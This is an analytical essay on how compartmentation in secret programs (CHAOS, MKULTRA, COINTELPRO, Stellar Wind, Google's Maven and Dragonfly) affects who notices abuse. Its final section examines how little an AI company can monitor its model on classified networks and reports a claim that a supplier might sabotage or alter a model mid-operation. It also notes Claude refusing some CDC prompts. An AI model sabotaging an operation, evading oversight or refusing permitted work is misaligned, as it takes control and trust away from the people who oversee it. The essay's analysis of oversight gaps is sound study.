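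The CIA paid many of the researchers through intermediaries. John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist for 26 years, described one, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology. It gave grants as any foundation would and let recipients publish what they liked, and many never learned where the money came from. One of the studies was about refugees from the 1956 Hungarian uprising. Like Ana, the imagined engineer, researchers on a project like that could not have known from the work itself that it was part of a secret program.

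Other researchers could see an ethical problem in their own work without knowing who was paying for it. At a federal prison hospital for drug addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, the National Institute of Mental Health gave hallucinogens to prisoners who had volunteered and rewarded them with the drugs they were addicted to.

Far fewer people were involved in the most serious abuse. Undercover Bureau of Narcotics officers, acting for the CIA, secretly gave LSD to people without their consent, sometimes at CIA safehouses in New York and San Francisco. Gittinger, who used a safehouse to interview prostitutes about sexual habits and drugs, testified that he had known of tests on unwitting people.

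Philip Goldman, another former employee, had gone to check the West Coast operation's spending. He testified that he had only written down what the man there told him and no longer remembered what the project was. Kennedy replied that nobody unfamiliar with the project could have written Goldman's report. Decades later, Kennedy had no reliable way to tell whether compartmentation had kept Goldman ignorant or Goldman was using it as an excuse.

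The CIA also shut out the people best placed to object. In a chapter reprinted with the 1977 hearing, the Church Committee found that compartmentation had excluded the agency's medical staff from the main drug-testing program. The agency had also waived its normal administrative controls, which prevented the General Counsel, the Inspector General and the auditors from supervising the work properly.

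The CIA may have put more people at risk by keeping the Army uninformed. Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, jumped from a New York hotel window in 1953, about a week after the CIA gave him LSD without his knowledge. The Army later started one of its own LSD field tests partly because it believed the drug had no lasting effects. The committee thought the CIA's failure to report Olson's death might well have led to this unnecessary and potentially lethal program.

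### What the inspectors found, and what survived

The Inspector General's staff examined the division responsible for MKULTRA twice. In 1957 they learned a good deal about its drug work, including that the CIA had used drugs on 33 people in operations, but they missed the LSD tests on unwitting people. They did recognize some wrongdoing, and their survey warned that knowledge of the CIA's "unethical and illicit activities" would have serious political and diplomatic repercussions. The Church Committee quoted this warning as a partial explanation for the program's strict compartmentation, so recognizing the wrongdoing seems to have become a reason for more secrecy.

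In the spring of 1963 John Vance, a member of the same staff, learned of the tests on unwitting subjects during another survey. After the Inspector General reported on them, the agency halted the tests and tightened its controls on MKULTRA. This objection had the clearest effect of any raised inside the two programs. It came from someone whose job took him across compartments and whose report went to people who could act on it. By then the tests had been going on for years, and the public did not learn of them for another twelve years.

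The 1963 report also noted that the program kept no records of how it planned and approved its tests. In January 1973, Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the division, had his staff destroy most of the existing MKULTRA files on Helms's orders. Helms had proposed the program's special funding arrangement twenty years earlier. According to Kennedy, when Senate investigators asked about the experiments in 1975, they could not find anyone who remembered the details.

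Seven boxes of MKULTRA papers survived because a budget section had filed them in an unusual place. Financial papers on sensitive projects normally stayed in the project's own file, but in 1970 this section sent its MKULTRA papers to a records center outside Washington under its own name. Nobody could later explain why. Gottlieb's staff missed them in 1973, and CIA officials searching for the Senate missed them in 1975. In 1977 an employee answering Freedom of Information Act requests went through every listing for the division and found them. Most were vouchers and payment approvals, which revealed little about the experiments but included the names of many researchers and institutions. Accounting staff who understand very little of a secret program may still keep evidence that its leaders cannot easily find and destroy.

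### Schlesinger's order to report

James Schlesinger succeeded Helms as director in February 1973, during Watergate, the scandal over a break-in at Democratic Party offices and the White House's attempt to cover it up. He ordered staff to report activities that "might be construed by reasonable people to be outside" the CIA's legal charter, as quoted by Erowid, an online library that reproduces part of their answers. The answers, known as the Family Jewels, came to about 700 pages.

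Under this order, staff could report whatever looked doubtful in their own part of the agency without recognizing it as an abuse, proving that it was illegal or knowing what it was connected to. Only the people who read the answers needed an overall view. One contents page in the file lists ten offices of the clandestine service, with entries on CHAOS, placing agents among leftists, international telephone links and relations with local police. The Management Advisory Group's old memoranda went to the Inspector General for the same review.

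In terms of the earlier example of ten compartments, Schlesinger gave nobody a second compartment but had all ten report to one place.

His order had two weaknesses. Gottlieb had destroyed the MKULTRA files a few months before it reached the staff, so it could collect only what people remembered or had kept elsewhere. It also depended on having a director who wanted the answers. If Helms had issued it, he would have been asking his staff to report on him, because he had approved or protected much of the questionable work.

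The review led to changes before the public heard of it. In August 1973 Colby, who was taking over from Schlesinger, limited CHAOS to collecting information abroad and allowed attention to Americans only when it was incidental. The agency closed CHAOS in March 1974. The threat of exposure had probably helped bring about these changes, since Schlesinger was apparently preparing for the Watergate investigations. That would fit the Church Committee's finding that many abusive domestic programs ended only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to.

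Once the fragments were gathered in one place, a single leak could also reveal much more. In December 1974, Hersh (1974) reported in *The New York Times* on CIA operations against the antiwar movement. His sources told him that the check Schlesinger ordered had found evidence of dozens of other illegal activities inside the United States since the 1950s, including break-ins, wiretaps and secret inspection of mail. According to a cable held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, President Ford wanted a written report from the CIA within 48 hours. He set up the Rockefeller Commission on January 4, 1975. The CIA did not release the full file until 2007, under pressure from a lawsuit, according to The Black Vault's *The Family Jewels Collection*.

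### COINTELPRO, where agents could see the purpose

The FBI's COINTELPRO program lasted longer than CHAOS, even though many of the people carrying it out could see its purpose. The Church Committee reported that the bureau began it in the mid-1950s to disrupt and discredit the Communist Party and later turned it on peaceful protest groups. The committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* describes methods that included spreading damaging information about people to their families and friends, contacting their employers, and trying to promote violence between the Black Panther Party and other groups. An agent who wrote to a man's wife to break up their marriage would not need information from another compartment to understand the purpose.

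Outsiders exposed the FBI's COINTELPRO program. In March 1971, activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen files to newspapers and members of Congress. One of the documents bore the program's name, so reporters now knew what to ask about. In Pozen's terms, the burglars had turned a deep secret into a shallower one. The FBI ended the program the next month.

COINTELPRO is the hardest of the three programs to reconcile with the case against compartmentation. For about 15 years its secrecy depended on people who understood their own part in it and kept quiet, whether from loyalty, fear or agreement with the aim. Letting more FBI agents see the program might have changed little. The program seems to have lacked people with a different outlook, or someone outside the bureau with the power to intervene.

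| Program | Who knew | Who objected inside | How it came out | Years from start to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAOS | Helms, a staff of 52 and over 600 people briefed | The 14 managers and some division staff | Leak to the press, 1974 | 7 |
| MKULTRA | A small circle at the CIA; most outside researchers did not know the sponsor | The Inspector General's staff, in 1963 | Official inquiries, 1975; more detail from the surviving boxes, 1977 | 22 |
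| COINTELPRO | FBI headquarters and the agents who carried it out | Nobody whose objection exposed it | Burglary by activists, 1971 | About 15 |

### The programs nobody discovered

The table includes only programs that somebody exposed. It would look the same whether US agencies ran just these three abusive programs in the period or ran thirty, of which 90% stayed hidden. The record therefore cannot show how often compartmentation hides an abuse. Hagen raised this selection problem about Grimes's leak rates, and adding more exposed programs to the table would not solve it.

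The problem also skews which kinds of programs are known. A program is more likely to come out if its managers brief hundreds of people, keep thousands of files or make enemies willing to commit burglary than if it has twenty participants and no paperwork. The figures for years until exposure are probably too low as well, because they leave out programs that are still secret.

The exposed programs can still show how often reviewers looked for an abuse and missed it. The 1957 inspection missed the LSD tests, the budget office's team left without hearing of CHAOS, and the Inspector General's staff could not open the CHAOS files in 1972. Only the 1963 review uncovered an abuse and stopped it. Four reviews are too few for a reliable rate, and all of them concerned programs that eventually came out. Abuses that are still secret were probably harder to detect, so reviewers have probably done worse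 with them.

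## Who recognized the NSA's warrantless surveillance after 2001?

After the inquiries of the 1970s, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before conducting electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to do some of this surveillance without court orders. The program, code-named Stellar Wind, ran until early 2007. The White House kept almost all government lawyers out of it for the first two years, then let a few more in. Those lawyers' actions are the closest thing on record to a test of whether wider access helps insiders recognize misuse.

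Congress ordered a review of the surveillance in 2008. The inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence interviewed about 200 people and published a summary, *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Several central figures declined or never answered interview requests, so the account of the administration's reasons comes mostly from Alberto Gonzales, then the White House's chief lawyer. The government released a partly declassified version of the full report in April 2015 after *The New York Times* sued for it, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General.

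### What Stellar Wind collected

The NSA collected the content of telephone calls and internet messages, as well as their metadata, which records who contacted whom and when. The fullest account of the mechanics is a working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009).

To collect content, the NSA at first needed probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or was involved in international terrorism. It targeted about 37,000 phone numbers and email addresses this way, of which 8% belonged to targets in the United States. The metadata collection was much broader. Two telephone companies sent the NSA records of all calls on their long-distance and international networks, hourly or daily. Analysts then started from a suspect's number and traced that person's contacts, and usually the contacts' contacts. Ana, the imagined engineer, was improving a tool for this kind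 of work.

The first authorization was so loosely worded that it could have covered calls between two people inside the United States. When David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, pointed this out, NSA director Michael Hayden replied that his agency would not collect such calls.

### Three thousand people and five Justice Department officials

Hayden could approve access to the program for operational staff at the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, and he later delegated this power to the program's manager. Gonzales told investigators that President Bush himself decided whether anyone else got access. The Justice Department's inspector general found in *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) that, in practice, officials had to justify each request to Gonzales and Addington.

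The NSA cleared about 90 of its own employees for the surveillance program in the first week. The total number of people cleared passed 190 within a month and 500 by June 2002. At the end of 2003, five people at the Justice Department, not counting the FBI, were cleared.

| Organization | People cleared, October 2001 to January 2007 |
|---|---|
| NSA | 1,936 |
| FBI | 467 |
| CIA | 460 |
| Justice Department, without the FBI | 64 |
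| Congress | 60 |
| Surveillance court | 14 |
| White House | 14 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 13 |
| Defense Department, without the NSA | 5 |
| Total | 3,033 |

People with a clearance still saw only part of the program. Until May 2005 there were two levels of access, and the lower one covered only the program's existence. The president's authorizations stayed in a safe in Hayden's office. Even the head of the NSA's counterterrorism branch, who approved targets for interception, was not allowed to read them.

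About every 45 days, the CIA's terrorism analysts assessed the terrorist threat, and the president used their assessment to justify renewing the surveillance. At first the analysts had not been read into the program and did not know what their assessments were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph that recommended the surveillance. He recalled that a senior White House official had originally given him the text.

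The secrecy also led staff to break the program's own rules. The NSA's inspector general, whom the White House did not clear for the program until August 2002, named limited access to the authorization as a primary cause of two early violations, in which operators unknowingly exceeded terms they could not read. In February 2003 he learned of other violations that had never been reported to the responsible overseers, because none of the overseers had the clearance to see the report.

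### One lawyer, and an opinion the NSA could not read

The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the Justice Department, advises the executive branch on what the law allows. From October 2001 to May 2003, only one of its lawyers, John Yoo, knew about Stellar Wind. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, was never cleared for the program and learned of Yoo's work from the press. Colleagues normally review the office's opinions strictly, but nobody else there was cleared to review Yoo's opinions on the program.

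Yoo concluded that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches that protect national security. He finished his first opinion on the program on November 2, 2001, four weeks after it began. By then many people were already relying on assurances that the program was legal. Attorney General John Ashcroft had certified it on the day he learned of it, and his signature reassured Hayden. The NSA's general counsel told Hayden after one day that the program was lawful, but his office did not write down its reasoning. On October 8 Hayden told the first group of staff that the president had authorized the work and that the general counsel had found it legal, but he did not show them the authorization.

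No law required the attorney general's certification. Gonzales said the White House wanted it partly to reassure the NSA and the companies that would supply the data.

The NSA's lawyers asked to see the legal opinion supporting the program. Addington refused, but he read their general counsel a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. In December 2003 the agency's inspector general and deputy general counsel asked again, and Addington refused again. The inspector general thought it strange that the agency had to run a secret program that "everyone knew presented legal questions" without being told the legal theory. All three still said they could do their jobs without the opinion and had concluded on their own that the program was lawful.

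They could not check Yoo's facts, and his opinions misdescribed part of what the NSA was collecting. The NSA's lawyers knew what the agency collected but were not allowed to read the opinions, and Yoo apparently never consulted the NSA about them. As in the earlier example of the ten compartments, the two pieces of information that would have revealed the problem were held by different people. Jack Goldsmith, who later headed the Office of Legal Counsel, told investigators that the NSA might have caught the mismatch much sooner if it had seen the opinions.

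### An odd passage in a court application

James Baker, a Justice Department lawyer, noticed the program without being told. He ran the office that applied to the surveillance court for FISA orders. A few weeks after the September 11 attacks, an FBI colleague told him that "something spooky" was going on and that some FBI staff were nervous. Some weeks later, Baker read a draft application and noticed that a passage about links between telephone numbers did not give its source in the usual way. The lawyer responsible for the application said the FBI would say only that the information came from a "special collection".

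Baker refused to let the application go to the court. In January 2002, Daniel Levin, an aide to both the attorney general and the FBI director, persuaded the White House to read Baker into the program. Baker thought Yoo's opinion was legally flawed as soon as he read it and never changed his mind. But he was one of three people in the department who knew about the program, and he told investigators that he had neither the authority nor the legal staff to challenge it.

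Baker had some power over what went to the court. When a second application contained the same kind of passage, he declined to sign it unless the judge could know where the information came from. Levin took it to the judge instead and said only that it involved a special classified program. The judge approved it without asking questions. According to Levin, Addington said Baker should be fired for insubordination. But the White House soon agreed to brief the court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth. Until January 2006, Lamberth and his successor were the only judges on the court who knew about the program.

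Baker's refusal brought the program to Judge Lamberth's attention but had no effect on the surveillance. Lamberth was told that nobody was asking for his approval, and he said he was comfortable with the program.

### What the new lawyers found

When Yoo left in May 2003, the White House chose Patrick Philbin to replace him as Ashcroft's adviser on the program. Philbin persuaded Addington to admit Goldsmith, who became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October. Goldsmith got the new deputy attorney general, James Comey, admitted to the program early in 2004. Gonzales had perhaps hoped to keep each new lawyer from bringing in another. He told investigators that admitting more lawyers had comparatively little value because they would all "have opinions".

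They did. Philbin took his concerns to Ashcroft in August 2003, about three months after replacing Yoo. He and Goldsmith found three main problems:

- FISA has a section on war. It lets the president order surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares one. Yoo had argued that Congress did not mean FISA to limit the president in wartime, but he had not mentioned this section.
- Yoo had also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading Supreme Court case on how far a president can act against the will of Congress during a war. Baker had noticed this omission too.
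- Yoo's description of some of the collection did not match what the NSA was doing, so his opinions could not support it.

Ashcroft had certified Stellar Wind about 20 times on Yoo's advice. In a May 2004 memorandum, he wrote that he had misunderstood some of the NSA's activities until Philbin and Goldsmith explained them. He had known about the program from its first day, but his clearance had not enabled him to recognize the problem.

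Robert Mueller, the FBI director, had also been read in from the beginning. He said he first heard of the Justice Department's concerns on March 1, 2004.

### The confrontation of March 2004

In late 2003, despite their doubts about the program, the lawyers advised Ashcroft to keep certifying it while they worked on a better analysis. They warned the White House in December. By early March 2004, they had concluded that part of the program had no legal basis. The current authorization was due to expire on March 11.

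Ashcroft went into intensive care with pancreatitis on March 4, which left Comey as acting attorney general. On March 9 Comey told the White House that he could not support renewing the program unchanged. Cheney warned him that he would be risking thousands of lives. The next evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, took the authorization to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft told them that he shared the legal concerns and that in any case Comey, who was standing beside the bed, was now the attorney general.

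Bush renewed the program the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the Justice Department's. Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller drafted resignation letters, and Comey believed many others would follow. On March 12 Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush. By Comey's account, Bush had not been fully informed of the department's objections. A week later Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA shut that collection down on March 26.

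The lawyers had a lot of power in this dispute because the White House wanted their signature every six weeks. An analyst with the same doubts would have had nothing comparable to withhold. The surveillance still continued throughout the dispute. When Addington asked Hayden whether he would continue without the attorney general's certification, Hayden consulted his staff and lawyers and agreed. On March 12, the NSA wrote to the telephone companies that the president's counsel had approved the program this time, and the three main suppliers kept cooperating.

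The final result was modest. In May 2004, Goldsmith and Philbin completed a 108-page opinion that defended the remaining collection on a new basis, the resolution authorizing military force that Congress had passed after September 11. In July, after a gap of less than four months, the surveillance court's presiding judge authorized the NSA to resume collecting essentially the same internet metadata, with limits on who could see it.

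### How good a test was it?

According to the Justice Department's inspector general, six department officials had been given access to the program by the time of the confrontation: Yoo, Ashcroft, Baker, Philbin, Goldsmith and Comey. All except Yoo, who had written the legal justification, came to think it was flawed. This strongly supports the idea that admitting more people with the right training leads to problems being recognized. The inspector general came to a similar view, and did not believe that admitting a few more lawyers would have endangered national security when hundreds of operational staff already knew about the program.

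But these insiders were unusual, because their job was to judge whether the program was legal and their superiors expected them to put their names to the answer. Philbin and Goldsmith were also working two years after the attacks, whereas Yoo had written his first opinion within weeks of them, under heavy time pressure.

Yoo's other secret work suggests that the number of informed lawyers does not alone explain the difference. In the same period he drafted opinions on the CIA's interrogation of detainees, and the White House allowed more of the usual review for those. Another lawyer helped him, Philbin reviewed the opinions and Bybee approved them. Three or four informed lawyers had let the best known of these opinions through, but Goldsmith withdrew it in 2004, as the office's new head, because he found its reasoning unsound. Levin, who later ran the office, thought the second set of surveillance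 opinions was better because the lawyers who wrote it had heard several points of view, not because they were cleverer than Yoo.

Philbin came to object even though the White House had chosen him. A misuser who tries to fill a small circle with loyal people may misjudge some of them, particularly lawyers, whose professional reputations depend on what they sign.

### Thomas Tamm and the cases nobody would explain

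These events had all happened in secret. The public learned of Stellar Wind partly through a lawyer who did not know what the program was.

After his briefing in January 2002, Baker had to make sure that the surveillance court knew when an application relied on the program. His staff sent the NSA lists of telephone numbers and excerpts from draft applications, and the NSA wrote "yes" or "no" beside each one. The "yes" cases could go only to the presiding judge. Only Ashcroft could safely sign them, because the deputy attorney general at the time had not been read into the program. Baker could not tell his staff why. His deputy, Peggy Skelly-Nolen, recalled him saying that he needed to tell her something he could not tell her. Some of the lawyers were so uncomfortable that she reassigned their terrorism cases.

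Thomas Tamm joined this office in 2003. He later told *Newsweek* that he had noticed certain cases went only to the attorney general and the chief judge, and that colleagues referred to "the program". When he asked about it, one supervisor said it was probably illegal. In the spring of 2004 he called *The New York Times* from a pay phone in a Washington subway station. Although he could not describe the surveillance, he could tell a reporter that something was bypassing the normal court process.

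The secrecy arrangements had created the pattern that Tamm noticed. Information from Stellar Wind had to enter ordinary court applications to be of much use, and the lawyers who handled those applications knew what a normal one looked like. Outsiders would have much less to notice if a secret program never had to pass through a routine process.

The *Times* held its story for about a year at the government's request. The 2009 report by the Inspectors General of the DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI records that senior CIA officials joined meetings with an editor and a reporter to try to delay it. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau published the story in December 2005 and wrote that nearly a dozen current and former officials had spoken to them out of concern about the program's legality and oversight.

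Bush confirmed the interception of international calls the next day but did not mention the metadata collection. In Pozen's terms, the interception was now a shallow secret, while the metadata collection, the largest part of Stellar Wind, was still a deep one.

FBI agents searched Tamm's home in 2007. The Justice Department never charged him, but the District of Columbia's highest court censured him in 2016 for revealing a client's secrets.

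### Mark Klein's wiring diagrams

Mark Klein was a technician at an AT&T building in San Francisco and had no security clearance. In 2003 he learned that the company had built a locked room there that ordinary technicians could not enter. His job included maintaining nearby equipment, and its wiring diagrams showed that a splitter sent a copy of the internet traffic on certain fiber-optic cables into that room. A manager had told staff that an NSA representative was coming to interview a technician for a special job.

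Klein wrote down his suspicions in 2004 but did not go public. After the *Times* story appeared, he took his documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which used them in a lawsuit against AT&T. The story had provided a reason, missing from his diagrams, to think that the NSA was listening inside the United States without warrants. Congress effectively ended the lawsuit in 2008 by giving the phone companies immunity.

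His evidence was nearly the reverse of Tamm's. He knew exactly where the cables went but nothing about the legal authority. He could not see what happened to the traffic in the room or show which NSA program the room belonged to.

### Edward Snowden's route across the compartments

Edward Snowden worked as a systems administrator for NSA contractors and had no operational role in Stellar Wind, which had ended in its original form years earlier. According to his 2019 memoir, *Permanent Record*, he looked for the classified report on the program and could not find it. He later saw the NSA inspector general's draft of the report because it turned up on a computer system where it did not belong, and his duties included dealing with misplaced secret files. *The Guardian* published the draft on June 27, 2013.

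Like other administrators, he could access material from many compartments, and he read what he found. Security officials regard this broad access as a serious failure because it also let him take a great many files unrelated to surveillance of Americans.

He also revealed a court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The surveillance court had approved this successor to Stellar Wind's telephone collection in 2006 and had renewed it about every 90 days. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now sue, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorized the collection. The surveillance court's judges had been fully cleared for years but had heard only the government's side, so recognizing that the collection was unauthorized seems to have required an opposing party in court.

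### Why did so many people who knew stay quiet?

About 3,000 people were eventually cleared, and for four years nobody in the program's operations is known to have stopped it or made it public. The dozen or so officials who spoke to the *Times* would have been only about 0.4% of that total even if all of them had been cleared, and some, like Tamm, were not. This is the strongest evidence from the NSA case against the view that more knowledge leads to more objections.

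Some people at the NSA objected, including two senior officials who were not working on Stellar Wind. William Binney, a technical expert, has said that he retired in October 2001 after colleagues told him the agency was using his work to analyze Americans' communications. Thomas Drake has said that he complained to the agency's lawyers and was told that the program was legal.

Ignorance explains only some of the silence. Most operators had never read the authorization or Yoo's opinion, so they could not have found the errors that Philbin found. But they knew that the NSA was collecting communications inside the United States without court orders, which the agency had trained them for years not to do. They lacked the legal argument, which would have allowed them to say with confidence that something was wrong.

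Analysts probably deferred to the officials who had approved the program. They heard that the president had ordered the work, the attorney general had certified it and the NSA's own lawyers agreed. Few would think themselves better judges of constitutional law. Company lawyers were harder to reassure because they had to consider whether their employers could be sued. The NSA approached at least seven companies. Three cooperated fully, one gave minimal help and two decided against taking part, one of them over its legal liability. The NSA dropped the seventh when the company's general counsel wanted an outside legal opinion, because the agency did not want to tell another person about the program.

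Many people working on the program agreed with it. They expected another attack, and those Hayden chose had spent their careers looking for foreign threats. Two companies contacted the NSA after September 11 to ask how they could help. The program also had limits. NSA managers checked the reasons for targeting people in the United States, and the agency's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. An insider who searched the target lists for journalists or opposition politicians would presumably have found nothing to report.

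Officials still defend the program on similar grounds. Hayden said it would almost certainly have identified two of the September 11 hijackers if it had existed earlier. He also pointed out that he and other NSA officials had briefed members of Congress dozens of times and that none had told him to stop. It is doubtful that those briefings were a useful check. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Cheney in July 2003 that he could not evaluate the program because he was neither a lawyer nor a technician and was not allowed to consult anyone who was. Most of the intelligence officials the inspectors general interviewed had trouble naming a specific success the program had directly produced. Some at the CIA blamed the secrecy, saying too few working-level analysts had been read in to make good use of the information.

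Fear is the hardest motive to measure, since people who kept quiet out of fear had no reason to tell an inspector general. Everyone had signed a non-disclosure agreement backed by criminal penalties, and Addington's remark about firing Baker suggests how a more junior objector might have been treated. The FBI searched suspected leakers' homes in 2007, too late to explain why people kept quiet in the early years. On the available evidence, deference and agreement probably mattered more than fear for most of the operational staff. Compartmentation also strengthened deference more than the other motives, because the staff were relying on a legal opinion that they could not read and hardly anyone had checked.

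## Can AI company staff tell how their models are used on classified networks?

A company that supplies an AI model to a classified network may deliver it once and learn almost nothing about how it is used. By contrast, the phone companies in Stellar Wind knew what they were giving the NSA, because they sent the records themselves. The AI company's engineers know better than most people what the model can do, so they would be valuable witnesses to abuse if they could see it.

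### Two Google projects in 2018

Google's staff have protested against a project that many of them knew about and one that managers had hidden from nearly all of them. The first was Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to detect objects in drone video. Employees discussed Google's role on internal mailing lists early in 2018, and the news site Gizmodo reported it that March. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google let the contract expire in March 2019, and the data company Palantir took over the work.

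The second was Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. In August 2018, Ryan Gallagher reported in *The Intercept*, using leaked documents, that Google had been developing it since 2017 and that only a few hundred of the company's 88,000 employees knew. Within weeks, about 1,400 employees had signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. People involved in the project later said that managers had kept Google's security and privacy reviewers out of key meetings, much as the CIA had kept its Inspector General's staff away from the CHAOS files. In July 2019, a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

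About 4.5% of the workforce signed the Maven petition. If 300 people knew about Dragonfly and the same share had been willing to sign a petition against it, about 14 people would have signed, and nobody could have circulated the petition without revealing the project. Signing a petition at a private company is much less risky than leaking classified information, so 4.5% is far too high an estimate of s, the chance that someone who recognizes an abuse in a secret program acts on it. Even so, someone among the few hundred people who knew about Dragonfly leaked it.

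The people who built each project could see its purpose. An engineer who programs a search engine to hide banned topics knows that it is for censorship. But the AI models that companies now supply to the military are general tools. The same model can summarize a supply contract or search a politician's messages, and its developers cannot tell from the model which it will be used for.

### From a company's servers to a classified network

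Suppose Ben's job at an AI company is to look for misuse of its model. When ordinary customers use the model on the company's servers, classifiers score their prompts for signs of harm. Ben can investigate an account with high scores and suspend it. If one account had the model summarize the private messages of the same 20 politicians every night, he could notice the pattern, although he would not know whether a court had approved the surveillance.

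Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the company processes their prompts without storing them afterwards. A classifier can still check each prompt as it arrives, but Ben has no history to read, so he may miss a pattern that emerges only over several weeks.

When an AI company's model reaches a customer through an intermediary, the company's staff are a step further from how it is used. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude reached classified users through Amazon's Top Secret cloud and Palantir's software. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews (2026) in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'*, referring to large language models such as Claude. People at Palantir told Albergotti that these models usually make up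 only 10% to 20% of a custom application. The rest may include the database, the list of targets and the screen where an official reads the results. Even if Ben could read the prompts, he might see only a request to extract names and dates from a paragraph.

An air-gapped network has no connection that could send prompts back to Ben's company. The company hands over the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and other people run them on computers the company cannot reach. The logs, which record prompts, answers and any actions the model took, stay inside the network with whoever operates those computers. An inspector with the right access could still read them if the operator has kept them.

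Ben's company can have someone look at the logs only if that employee has a clearance and the agency agrees that they have a need-to-know. An agency that wanted to hide an abuse could refuse on ordinary security grounds.

### The question about the Maduro raid

In early January 2026, US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Two sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the operation (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*), but Axios could not establish what Claude did. Albergotti reported that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but thought it had played no meaningful part in the capture.

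Government officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. A senior administration official, quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official said the question implied disapproval, because people had been shot. The conversation took place during a regular check-in between the two companies. A senior Defense Department official told Albergotti that the Palantir executive was alarmed and reported it to the Pentagon. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* relays *The Wall Street Journal*'s version, in which the employee asked *how* Claude had been used. That would suggest Anthropic already knew it had been.

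Anthropic called this account false. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the account again when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth raised it with him on February 24, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

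Both versions could be sincere if one side heard a technical question and the other an objection. The later lawsuit did not settle the matter. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, attributed the remark to an unnamed executive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the raid. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

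If the officials' account is right, Anthropic had to ask another company how its own model had been used, and that company then told the customer about the question.

### How much could Anthropic see?

In February 2026, a source told Fox News that Anthropic had visibility into both classified and unclassified use of Claude and was confident that all of it had followed the company's rules. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), one unnamed source doubted that Anthropic could see enough to be comfortable with every use, and another said that it could.

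By April, Anthropic was telling an appeals court that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The District Court in California gave the details in August, drawing on evidence that the government did not dispute:

- Anthropic's role in deployment ended with providing the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Afterwards it could not access, change or shut down the model.
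- It could not view the Pentagon's prompts.
- Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The safeguard could not block anything either.
- Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of whether the Pentagon followed them.

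In February, Anthropic wanted to reassure the public that the military was following the company's rules. In court, it was fighting a claim that it might sabotage its models, and its best defense was that it had no access to them. The court evidence is still much stronger, because it came from executives' formal declarations and the government, which knows its own networks and had a strong reason to object, did not contest it. The earlier "visibility" may have consisted of what partners reported in meetings. If so, the company's confidence depended on those partners knowing about any abuse and being willing to mention it.

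A supplier can learn something about how its model is used from customers' complaints. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic found out and worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. But a customer has no reason to complain when the model carries out misuse without difficulty. According to Anthropic, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

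Usage rules can also lead a customer to reveal a plan in advance. Albergotti reported that in 2025 Anthropic declined requests from contractors for federal law enforcement agencies because the contractors wanted exceptions for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. But someone plotting to spy on the opposition would have little reason to ask first, since the supplier could not detect a breach of the rules.

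### The designation and the court rulings

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026 to drop those too, and it refused. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for cases where an adversary might sabotage a national security system. He also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

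The District Court found that a four-page memorandum by Michael contained the government's whole rationale for excluding Anthropic. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He said this risk was growing partly because Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems".

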